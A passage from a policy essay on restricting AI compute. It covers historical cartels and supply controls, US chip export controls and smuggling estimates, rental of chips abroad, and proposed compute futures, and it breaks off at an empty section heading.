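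A chip quota could cause the same argument. If governments based each company's share on its factories' capacity, companies would have a reason to build more factories before the next review, even though the quota was meant to slow them down. Shares based on past sales would avoid this, but they would favour Nvidia and TSMC over newer competitors.

### The uranium cartel of the 1970s

In the 1960s the United States in effect closed its market to foreign uranium to protect its own mines. Producers elsewhere had far more uranium than they could sell. In 1972 companies from Canada, France, South Africa and Australia, together with the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, secretly divided up the remaining customers and set minimum prices. Several of their governments supported them. When a power company asked for offers, the companies chose in advance which of them would win, and the others quoted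 higher prices.

The uranium cartel seems to have been less successful than it looks from the rise in prices. Uranium rose from about $6 a pound in 1972 to about $40 in 1976, but by 1974 buyers were already paying more than the cartel's minimum prices, and the members stopped running it in 1975, before the price peaked.

Other events in those years could also have raised the price of uranium. The oil crisis of 1973 made nuclear power more attractive. The US government, which enriched most of the uranium for Western reactors, began to require its customers to commit years ahead, and they hurried to buy uranium. Australia delayed new mines. The reactor maker Westinghouse had promised power companies tens of millions of pounds of uranium at fixed prices without owning it, and in 1975 announced that it could not deliver. The cartel probably helped to start the price rise and made it somewhat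 steeper, but nobody has established exactly how much it contributed. The high price then encouraged so much new mining that uranium lost about half its value in the early 1980s.

### How long cartels last

The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on many cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and others survived for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but more often the problem was new producers, or members who could not agree on how to adjust when demand or technology changed.

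Levenstein and Suslow later studied about 80 international cartels that competition authorities had caught since 1990. Cartels tended to last longer if they had a plan for compensating members when sales shifted between them, and to end sooner if they punished suspected cheats. This does not quite fit the two-company example, in which the threat of punishment keeps both companies to the agreement. One possible explanation is that such a threat works only as long as nobody has to carry it out.

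Producers outside the tin agreement also did much to cause its collapse. An agreement to limit compute would be harder to maintain than most commodity agreements because the supply of compute grows so fast, whereas oil demand usually grows by a percent or two a year. Over five years, the members of a chip agreement would need to divide the total again for each of several generations of chips.

### The semiconductor agreement of 1986

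Governments have limited the supply of chips by agreement once before. In 1985 the price of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, collapsed. Japanese companies were investing heavily and gaining market share, and Intel and most other American makers stopped making DRAM. American companies accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make.

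In September 1986 the US and Japan signed an agreement under which the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum chip price for each Japanese company, based on that company's costs, and revised it every quarter. Japan's government promised to watch prices in other countries too, since American customers could otherwise have bought cheap chips there. In a confidential letter, it also acknowledged the American industry's hope that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would roughly double to a little over 20% within five years.

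Some Japanese chips still sold cheaply in Asia. In early 1987 Japan's trade ministry pressed companies to cut production. The United States was not satisfied, and in April it imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including laptop computers and power tools.

Memory chips normally get much cheaper every year, but over the next two years they became more expensive. A 256-kilobit chip that cost about $2 in 1986 cost more than twice as much on the open market in 1988. The agreement was not the only reason, as sales of personal computers were booming and manufacturers had trouble switching to the next generation of chips. But the production cuts came just before the shortage and very likely made it worse.

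American computer makers paid the higher prices. Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, so they received most of the extra income, which helped pay for their next factories. Texas Instruments and Micron, which had stayed in the business, also benefited, but few of the American companies that had left came back.

South Korea gained the most in the long run. Samsung had been losing money on memory chips, but high prices in 1988 made that business profitable while the company was still catching up. By the early 1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world. When the United States and Japan renewed their agreement in 1991, they dropped the price floors but kept the target of a 20% foreign share of Japan's chip market, which foreign companies reached at the end of 1992.

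Governments can restrict chip supply, at least for a few years, when one of them can threaten the other's exports. Under the 1986 US-Japan agreement, they had much less control over who benefited. An agreement today might hold off newcomers for longer, because advanced processors are much harder to copy than the DRAM of the 1980s, and new producers would depend on ASML for the best lithography machines. The memory market is easier to enter. The Chinese company CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM, and a limit on South Korean and American memory could help it as the 1986 agreement helped Samsung.

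### Why a safety limit is harder to keep

A cartel restricts output to raise its members' profits, so it stops cutting when further cuts would lower those profits. A safety limit might have to reduce output well beyond that point.

| Total output | Price | Each company earns | A cheater earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (open competition) | $40 | $900 | $900 |
| 45 (the cartel's choice) | $55 | $1,012.50 | $1,139 |
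| 30 | $70 | $900 | $1,406 |
| 20 | $80 | $700 | $1,600 |

Two companies that had been competing would welcome a limit of 45 units. At 30 units they earn only what they earned before, so the threat of returning to open competition no longer deters cheating, and the gain from cheating is four times as large as in the cartel. At 20 units both companies would earn more if the agreement collapsed. A limit this strict can last only if someone outside the industry enforces it.

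The makers of the best AI chips have even less reason to agree to limit supply. A company with no competitors would already make 45 units, because that earns it the highest profit, $2,025. A limit of 30 would cut its profit to $1,800. TSMC and Nvidia are closer to this position than to that of two equal rivals, so Sastry and colleagues expect a production quota to cost the leading chip companies money.

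That conclusion assumes that the companies have already chosen the most profitable price and output, which may not have been true during the 2026 shortage. If Nvidia had kept its prices down to avoid angering regular customers, a quota would have given it an excuse to raise them. The higher prices might then have made up for the sales lost to a small cut in output, though almost certainly not for those lost to a deep one.

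### Chipmakers, governments and developers

An agreement among chip companies to limit supply would need few members. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced processors, so limiting their supply would depend mostly on one company. An agreement is more natural in high-bandwidth memory, which has three main producers. Samsung, Hynix and several other memory makers fixed DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and paid about $730 million in American fines for it. But they colluded to raise their profits, and are unlikely to give up profits for safety without a law that binds all of them. Competition law would probably also forbid them to try.

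Governments can pass such a law. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the supply chain, and they could check the output of a few dozen factories much more easily than Texas could watch thousands of wells. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has kept common export rules for decades, but most of its members have lost little business because of them. Under a chip quota, some countries would lose a great deal. Taiwan and South Korea would lose export income, and the United States would have to share decisions about how fast its own AI companies could grow. Levenstein and Suslow's findings suggest that countries that lose less should compensate those that lose more, and that they should agree on the formula before they need it.

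AI developers could also make an agreement as buyers. If the largest ones ordered fewer chips, prices would fall, so unlike chipmakers they would save money by holding back. But other customers would buy the chips they left. In 2026, when factories were fully booked, a cut in the biggest developers' orders would mostly have moved chips to companies further down the queue. That might still delay the most advanced models, but it would not limit the total number of chips sold.

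Developers also have an unusual reason to cheat. In the two-company example, a company keeps its promise because it expects to lose money in later years if it doesn't. A developer that believes a one-year lead in AI could decide the competition has little reason to fear what its rivals might do afterwards, and it would suspect them of thinking the same way. An agreement among developers therefore needs quick and reliable checks more than an oil cartel does. Five or six companies could cheat by renting chips through somebody else.

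### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a chipmakers' OPEC, but so far its members have wanted to make supply more secure, not to limit it. The United States launched the coalition on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the UAE joined next, according to the Hudson Institute.

The coalition grew quickly. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, American officials named Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands as new signatories and counted more than 20 supporters in all. They also presented a declaration that favours growth over restrictions, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The European Commission signed the founding declaration on behalf of the EU. Taiwan attended but did not sign, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

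The Netherlands matters most of these because of ASML. Martindale (2026) points out in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* that the country joined despite a continuing dispute over the MATCH Act, the American bill that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A production quota could well cause a similar dispute. The two countries easily agreed on a general declaration but are still arguing over a measure that would reduce a Dutch company's sales.

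On 15 November 2026 ten countries, the nine early members and India, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. It aims, among other things, to stop unauthorised transfers, and it sets up five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on technology security. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign.

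Funding and enforcement are still uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The department has also offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would begin in Panama and compare shipping records with customs declarations to identify suspicious shipments. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmation that anyone had won the contract.

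Pax Silica could contribute most to safety by tracking chips and keeping them from smugglers. A working cargo system could later help to check a quota, much as the ban on shipping hot oil helped Texas enforce its quotas. But a long list of signatories is no evidence that those countries would accept a quota. The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration six months after it left OPEC, whose quotas had limited its sales. Colgan found that OPEC membership brought countries more foreign ambassadors but hardly changed how much oil they pumped. Governments may value a place in Pax Silica for similar diplomatic benefits.

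### Evidence from the UAE, and a trial with memory

The UAE's departure will help show whether OPEC's quotas restrain its members. While the war disrupts shipping, researchers can't separate the effect of leaving from everything else. Once Gulf exports return to normal, they can compare the UAE's output with that of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. If the UAE keeps pumping well above its old quota while the others stay within theirs, Colgan has probably underestimated OPEC. If all three pump as much as they like, his conclusion will look stronger.

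For chips, the most useful number is how much prices would rise if output fell. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products. At that margin, a 10% cut in output would leave its profit unchanged if prices rose by about 8%. Nvidia and its suppliers presumably have their own estimates of how customers would respond, and a government serious about a quota could require them to share these in confidence, so that it would know whether to expect cooperation or prolonged resistance from the industry.

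Governments could also try a small quota before they needed a large one. The United States and South Korea might limit output of high-bandwidth memory to 5% below what the companies had planned for a year, with inspectors counting the chips at the factory and a separate team estimating production from deliveries of materials. If the count and the estimate agreed, cheating would be manageable. At the end of the year, the governments would face the harder task of dividing up the next total, and by then they could see how much CXMT had expanded.

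## Do buyers find a way round the limits?

Even if every supplier keeps to an agreement, the buyers it cuts off can smuggle the good, use less of it, replace it or produce it themselves. Some can also bargain by withholding something the suppliers need. These responses take time, so most limits work for a while. The length of the delay matters for AI safety because five years leaves far more time for research and lawmaking than six months.

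### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb, wanted to keep uranium from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. His staff first had to find out where it was, so they went through tens of thousands of documents and collected information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

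In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy uranium and thorium (another metal that can yield bomb material). The article *Manhattan Project feed materials program* says that Groves paid $37.5 million into a special account, exempt from the usual audits. In 1944 the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo. The next year Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Congo's richest mine.

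By December 1945 the Trust seemed close to success. Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, a secret letter to the Secretary of War, that the Trust's member countries controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. He considered Soviet ore far inferior and thought the Soviet Union probably could not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Groves told officials that year that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but in their first estimate, which the CIA dates to October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953.

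The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves's letter. Stalin did disregard the cost. He sent geologists all over the country, but the promising deposits in Central Asia were so remote that mining them required years of construction. Most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet scientists found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany at the end of the war. By 1948 Soviet-controlled mines produced enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment. Spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb.

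The Trust could buy nearly all the uranium on the market and still fail to prevent a bomb programme, because one needs so little. Groves assumed that 100 tons of material was enough to start one, about 6% of what the Trust bought from the Congo in 1944. Compute has the same problem, since even a very large training run needs only a tiny part of the world's chips.

Soviet scientists were short of uranium in the first years after the war, so the Trust may well have delayed them. Historians cannot easily tell by how much, since stolen designs saved time in other parts of the Soviet project. Groves also did not know how quickly Soviet mining was growing. As late as 1948 he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to match the American project.

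Uranium was also less scarce than he had thought. Time later reported that a congressional committee had found the armed forces could have as many bombs as they considered necessary, given several years to develop the mines.

### China's rare earth quotas

In the early 2000s China produced 97% of the world's rare earths and limited exports by quota. In 2010 it cut the quota by 40%. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stalled. Japanese companies reported weeks of delays, according to CNAS, while IUPUI's *Providing for the Common Defense* says the embargo lasted nearly two months. China denied ordering one. FPRI's *Digging Deeper* (2019) argues that the quota cut probably had older motives, such as giving foreign processing companies a reason to move to China.

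Rare earth prices rose nearly tenfold, peaked in mid-2011 and had lost most of the increase by the end of 2012. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), the political scientist Eugene Gholz concluded that market forces, rather than government policy, had quickly corrected the problem. Levi (2014), in *Does China Have a Rare Earth Weapon?*, summarises Gholz as finding that China had far less leverage than many people believed.

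Smugglers were among the first to respond to China's cut in its rare earth export quota. *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, by the blogger catand, puts smuggling at the equivalent of 10–30% of China's official production, which was about 90,000 tonnes a year. The cut removed about 20,000 tonnes of legal exports, so smuggling on that scale could have replaced between about half and all of the loss, although some of it predated the cut. Other exporters mixed rare earths with common metals, because the quota did not cover the mixtures.

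Manufacturers also reduced their use of rare earths. Hitachi and other magnet makers redesigned their products to need less, and Japanese companies learned to recycle rare earths from old electronics. New supply from mines came last. The Australian company Lynas began mining in 2011 and opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2012. The Mountain Pass mine in California also resumed production in 2012, when prices were already falling.

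Low prices then undid part of the adjustment. China abolished the quotas in January 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and the owner of Mountain Pass went bankrupt that June. Its successor reopened the mine but for years sent the ore to China for refining. New mines had opened outside China, but little of the refining had moved there.

### Why the controls of 2025 did more

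In April 2025 China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures in electric cars and missiles. Within weeks car factories ran short of magnets, and in May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the licences have remained in force.

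A quota limits total exports but lets traders choose the buyers. With licences, Chinese officials learn who each buyer is and what the material is for, so they can approve a sale to a toymaker and refuse one to an arms manufacturer. The new rules also covered magnets that contain the seven elements.

Smugglers had fewer suppliers too, since China had closed many illegal mines and merged its legal producers into a few state-controlled groups. The mines that opened elsewhere after 2010 mostly produced lighter elements. Gholz's conclusion was sound for 2010, but the adjustment he described depended on smugglers, spare deposits and loopholes that China had since reduced.

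In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths and even foreign products that contain Chinese ones. It suspended them after trade talks. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. That suspension was set for 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). On 9 November 2026 China extended its own suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

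China also used its rare earths to win some access to chips. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a restricted AI chip, in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over rare earth magnets. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable to withhold in 1945. A country that limits chip exports has to expect that a buyer like China will retaliate by restricting exports of its own, and that it will have to lift the chip limits if the retaliation hurts enough.

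The United States has since tried to prevent a repeat of 2015. In July 2025 the Defense Department guaranteed the new owner of Mountain Pass a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for two important rare earths, so that cheap Chinese exports could not bankrupt it. In February 2026 the White House announced a stockpile of critical minerals, backed by a $10 billion government loan, and proposed common price floors with its allies. A price floor keeps a new mine or refinery in business after the shortage ends, but it does not speed up construction.

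### American chip controls since 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, traces the American controls on AI chips to a rule of 7 October 2022. The bureau has changed the controls many times since.

- October 2022: The bureau restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits.
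- October 2023: The bureau tightened the limits to cover those chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20.
- December 2024: A further Bureau of Industry and Security rule restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, to hold back China's own production.
- January 2025: The Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. Close allies could buy freely, but most other countries could import only about 50,000 H100s each by the end of 2027, with exceptions for approved companies.
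- April 2025: The Trump administration required licences for the H20. China had already bought almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.
- May 2025: The administration announced, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the January rule.
- July 2025: The administration let H20 sales resume, but China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
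- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case sales to China of the more powerful H200. Exports of a chip could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and could not delay American orders.
- November 2026: Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, and the bureau restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad.

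The country quotas of January 2025 never took effect, so nobody knows how buyers would have evaded them. Governments and industry defeated them by protesting instead. The new rule of November 2026 formally removed most of what remained, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The H200 sales were small and brief. According to CNAS, they stalled in early 2026, and in March Nvidia moved some H200 factory capacity to newer chips that American companies had already ordered. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped without explaining why. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

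### Counting smuggled chips

Smugglers needed about a year to respond to the tighter rules. CNAS (October 2023) guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS 2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000.

The researchers estimated the figure of 140,000 chips by modelling two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large quantities directly from server makers and forward some of them. For each route, the researchers chose plausible ranges for the number of companies and the size of their orders, then had a computer draw values from those ranges many times. The results ran from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand,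 with a median of 140,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the median without the range.

As a rough check, the researchers found 132 online advertisements for restricted chips in China. The stock sellers mentioned implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may exaggerate. The likely profits from three reported smuggling cases totalled about $140 million, more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

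Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch AI used two methods. The first collected court cases and news reports about chips that left legitimate channels, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

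The first figure depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators discover. If they know of 150,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China and have discovered 80% of the total, the total is just under 190,000. If they have discovered 25%, it is 600,000, and if they have discovered 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers all three rates possible.

Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the computing power in its list of allegations. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seemed to hold 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. Megaspeed denies smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially"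 all of the chips. If so, the alleged total would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000, but the estimate from sellers in China would not change.

Trade statistics suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about a million H100s, or more computing power if many of the chips are newer. China reports server imports from Taiwan 75 times as large as the exports Taiwan reports to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent. Some of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues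 work for SemiAnalysis, which keeps its more detailed evidence for paying customers, so outsiders cannot check the total.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can avoid smuggling by renting chips in other countries. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if the chips' owner was not headquartered in China. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the chips for their own foreign branches, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, put servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

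The November rule closes part of this route. Any data centre that already rents more computing power to Chinese companies than the limit allows has 90 days to obtain a licence. A company cannot easily stay under the limit by splitting its work between sites, because data centres that share their workload over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. It could still rent from several unconnected operators, which would work for many small jobs but not for one very large training run.

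*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. As rental became harder, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips in China rose to $2.8 million.

Rented chips have a safety advantage over smuggled ones because they stay in a known building outside China, where the owner can keep records of large jobs and cut off a dangerous customer. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued, in a piece published by CNAS, for renting chips to China instead of selling them. If the new rule pushes Chinese developers from foreign data centres to smugglers, the United States will know less about what they are doing. The rule may still be worth that loss if it leaves them with less compute overall.

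### What China makes itself

China's own chips are the slowest way round the controls but the hardest for other countries to stop. By Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production combined. At its late-2025 shipping rate, Huawei would take five quarters to replace the 660,000 that smugglers had probably supplied.

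Some of Huawei's output also came from abroad. CSIS reports an allegation that the company used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Huawei's early sales therefore probably overstate what Chinese factories could make alone, and it cannot count on getting chips this way again. Those factories cannot buy ASML's best lithography machines, and since December 2024 they have had trouble importing high-bandwidth memory.

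Developers in China have been slow to switch to Chinese chips. According to CNAS, 22 notable models built entirely in China by early 2025 have publicly known hardware, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

### How quickly buyers adjusted

| Limit | Time to large new supply | Could the supplier see what buyers were doing? | Who adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, from 1944 | About 4 years | Hardly | The Soviet state |
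| Rare earths, 2010 | 1–3 years | Only in part, because of smuggling | Mostly companies and smugglers |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Not yet for the heavier elements | Yes, through licence applications | Governments and companies |
| AI chips, from 2022 | Not yet after 4 years | Only in part | Smugglers, foreign cloud companies, Huawei and the Chinese state |

Chips have taken the longest to replace. A government that already has ore can open a mine with enough labour and money, as Stalin did, but a chip factory depends on machines that only a few foreign companies know how to build. Limits on chips therefore delay new production for longer than the limits on uranium and rare earths did. They delay smuggling much less, because hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of AI chips fit in one server, and a smuggler can label the box as tea or toys.

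The high cost of alternatives protects a supplier less than it may expect, because a government that thinks its security is at stake will pay prices that an ordinary company would not. Groves correctly saw that Soviet ore would be very costly, but wrongly concluded from this that the Soviet Union would not mine it.

The amount a buyer needs also differs. A developer could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a year with 8,000 H100s, about 1% of what smugglers probably brought into China by the end of 2025. The controls therefore cannot prevent a determined Chinese developer from completing such a run. They can do more to limit how many experiments the developer runs and how many AI agents it uses, since both need large numbers of chips every day.

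### Delay or independence?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls will backfire. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips and software. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but China's rare earth export quotas did help foreign competitors in this way. High prices funded new mines outside China, though the owner of California's Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt when cheap Chinese exports returned.

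By the same reasoning, selling good American chips at low prices might hold Huawei back, but only if the Chinese government let its companies buy them. In 2025 it restricted the H20 after Washington allowed sales again. It had also set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls. China clearly wanted its own chips anyway, although the controls may have made it willing to pay more and wait longer for them.

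Supporters of controls also point out that as long as TSMC's factories are full, selling chips to China immediately increases China's share of the world's compute, but any harm to Huawei would come later, if at all. Chinese models are only months behind, though the gap might be smaller if their developers could buy chips freely.

So far the evidence suggests that the controls have delayed Chinese substitutes. Three years after the first rule, Huawei was still shipping less than 5% as much computing power as Nvidia, and Chinese developers still wanted foreign chips enough to pay smugglers high prices for them. The controls on chipmaking machines are probably a large part of the reason. Controls on finished chips give Huawei more customers, but without the restricted machines it cannot easily make enough chips to supply them.

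Independence would still harm safety after the delay ends. A register of chips that starts at TSMC would miss those made in China, and a supplier can no longer offer chips in return for inspections once the buyer has enough of its own. People who expect the most dangerous AI within a few years have good reason to accept this harm and use the time, but those who expect to need joint oversight with China for decades have more reason to keep selling or renting some chips on strict conditions.

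### Evidence due in 2027

The 90-day deadline for licences falls in February 2027. The bureau could replace the current guesses about remote access by publishing how much computing power data centres have applied to rent to Chinese companies, even if only as a total. The figure would still leave out operators who broke the rule.

Rental prices would show how much the controls restrict Chinese buyers. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that Chinese companies then had little trouble getting them. If prices in China were much higher and stayed that way, it would mean that smuggling and domestic production were not keeping up with demand. Researchers would need to compare identical chips on similar contracts, because the shortage of 2026 raised prices everywhere.

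Inspectors could also narrow the smuggling estimates by using visits or location checks to look for a random sample of the restricted chips that Nvidia had sold in South-East Asia. A sample of 1,000 chips would show the missing share to within about three percentage points. Epoch AI currently has to allow for anywhere from a tenth to four fifths of smuggling being discovered.

It is harder to measure whether the controls speed up Chinese independence, because nobody can observe a China without them. The best available evidence is Huawei's output and the share of new Chinese models trained on Chinese chips. If both rise sharply after the restrictions of November 2026, while imports of chipmaking machines stay flat, Huang's argument will look stronger. If developers mainly delay their models or look for new smugglers, the controls are still slowing China down.

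## Would a futures market in compute help safety?

Rents for AI chips would help show how well export controls are working, but most companies rent chips under private contracts and keep the price secret. A futures market would publish a price for compute every day, along with traders' guesses about prices over the next few years. It would not limit how many chips anyone could use, so any safety benefit would have to come from the information in its prices or from shifting losses between companies.

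### One chip for one month

CME Group, which runs some of the largest American futures exchanges, plans separate futures contracts on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month, and traders will be able to choose any month up to three years ahead. The contracts pay out in cash based on an index of hourly rents from the price-data firm Silicon Data. A one-cent change in the index changes the value of a contract by $7.30.

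Suppose a start-up will need 100 H100s for a month next spring and fears that rents will rise. It needs 73,000 GPU-hours, so it buys 100 futures contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index settles at $3.10, the start-up gains 60 cents an hour, or $43,800. Its rent rises from the planned $182,500 to $226,300, and the gain covers the difference exactly. If the index falls to $2.00, the start-up loses $36,500 on its futures and saves the same amount on rent.

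These prices are only an example. In early December 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 67% chance that the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, would rent for over $6.00 an hour that month, according to Macro Markets.

The exchange collects losses every day. If the futures price drops to $2.00 soon after the start-up buys, the start-up has to pay $36,500 at once, months before cheaper rent makes up for the loss. A company that is short of cash may then have to give up the hedge.

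### A different chip or a different cloud

The hedge works this well only if the start-up's own rent moves with the index. Suppose it rents H200s and their price rises from $3.50 to $5.00, while the H100 index rises only from $2.50 to $2.60. Its rent goes up by $109,500, but its futures bring in $7,300. In Sarı's figures, rents did rise much faster for the newest chips than for the H100's generation.

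A customer of a large cloud company could do even worse. CME's indices track only on-demand rents at "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in AI chips, and leave out giants such as Amazon and Google. If the start-up's rent at Amazon rises by 60 cents while the neoclouds cut their prices by 30 cents, it pays $43,800 more in rent and also loses $21,900 on its futures.

Traders call this mismatch basis risk. If ρ is the correlation between changes in a buyer's rent and changes in the index, the best possible hedge reduces the buyer's ups and downs by this much:

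reduction in volatility = 1 − √(1 − ρ²)

If futures prices have a correlation of 0.9 with a company's computing costs, hedging can cut the volatility of those costs by up to 56%, but at a correlation of 0.5 it can cut only 13%. Xing simulated futures on AI tokens during a boom in demand and found that they would cut this volatility by 62–78%, which requires a correlation above 0.9. The correlation may be much lower for real customers, because they rent many kinds of chips on varying terms.

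### The regulator's doubts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) must ensure that American exchanges list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. Futures usually need a good that is fungible (any unit is as useful as another), standardised, and traded often enough that a single order hardly moves the price. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026), the CFTC took the preliminary view that compute might not yet meet any of these conditions.

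The CFTC was also concerned that an index would cover only part of the market, because buyers and sellers agree on most prices in private, and that a few dominant companies might be able to set prices. It asked whether a cloud company could shift the index by changing its advertised rental prices, or by moving chips onto or off a rental platform that feeds the index. It had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

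The whole market is certainly big enough. In *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which the CFTC cites, finance professor Federico Bandi estimates that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provide computing worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4–4.0% of US economic output. That is about $3–9 for each of the roughly 140 billion GPU-hours those chips could supply in a year. But the estimate covers all installed chips, including the many that Google and others keep for their own use. On-demand rentals at neoclouds are a small part of this market.

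A price index based on a small sample of rentals is cheap to distort. Suppose an index draws on 50,000 GPU-hours of rentals a day and a contract settles on the month's average. Overpaying by $1 an hour on a tenth of those hours all month raises the average by 10 cents and costs a trader about $150,000. If the trader holds 20,000 contracts, the increase earns them $1.46 million.

Andrawes Bahou, who runs the price-data firm Compute Desk, told the CFTC that someone would probably manipulate indices based on short-term rentals, as 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) reports. His company offers a rival index, so he has an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic supports him. CME's partner, Silicon Data, also has an awkward connection, since its backer, the trading firm DRW, plans to trade the contracts that settle on its index.

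Limiting how many contracts one trader may hold and using an index based on many more transactions would both reduce the danger, although cloud companies could still distort the index. A former trader quoted by the AI news site Transformer points out that a provider can report a high price for its GPUs while secretly discounting the storage in the same package.

### What traders can buy in December 2026

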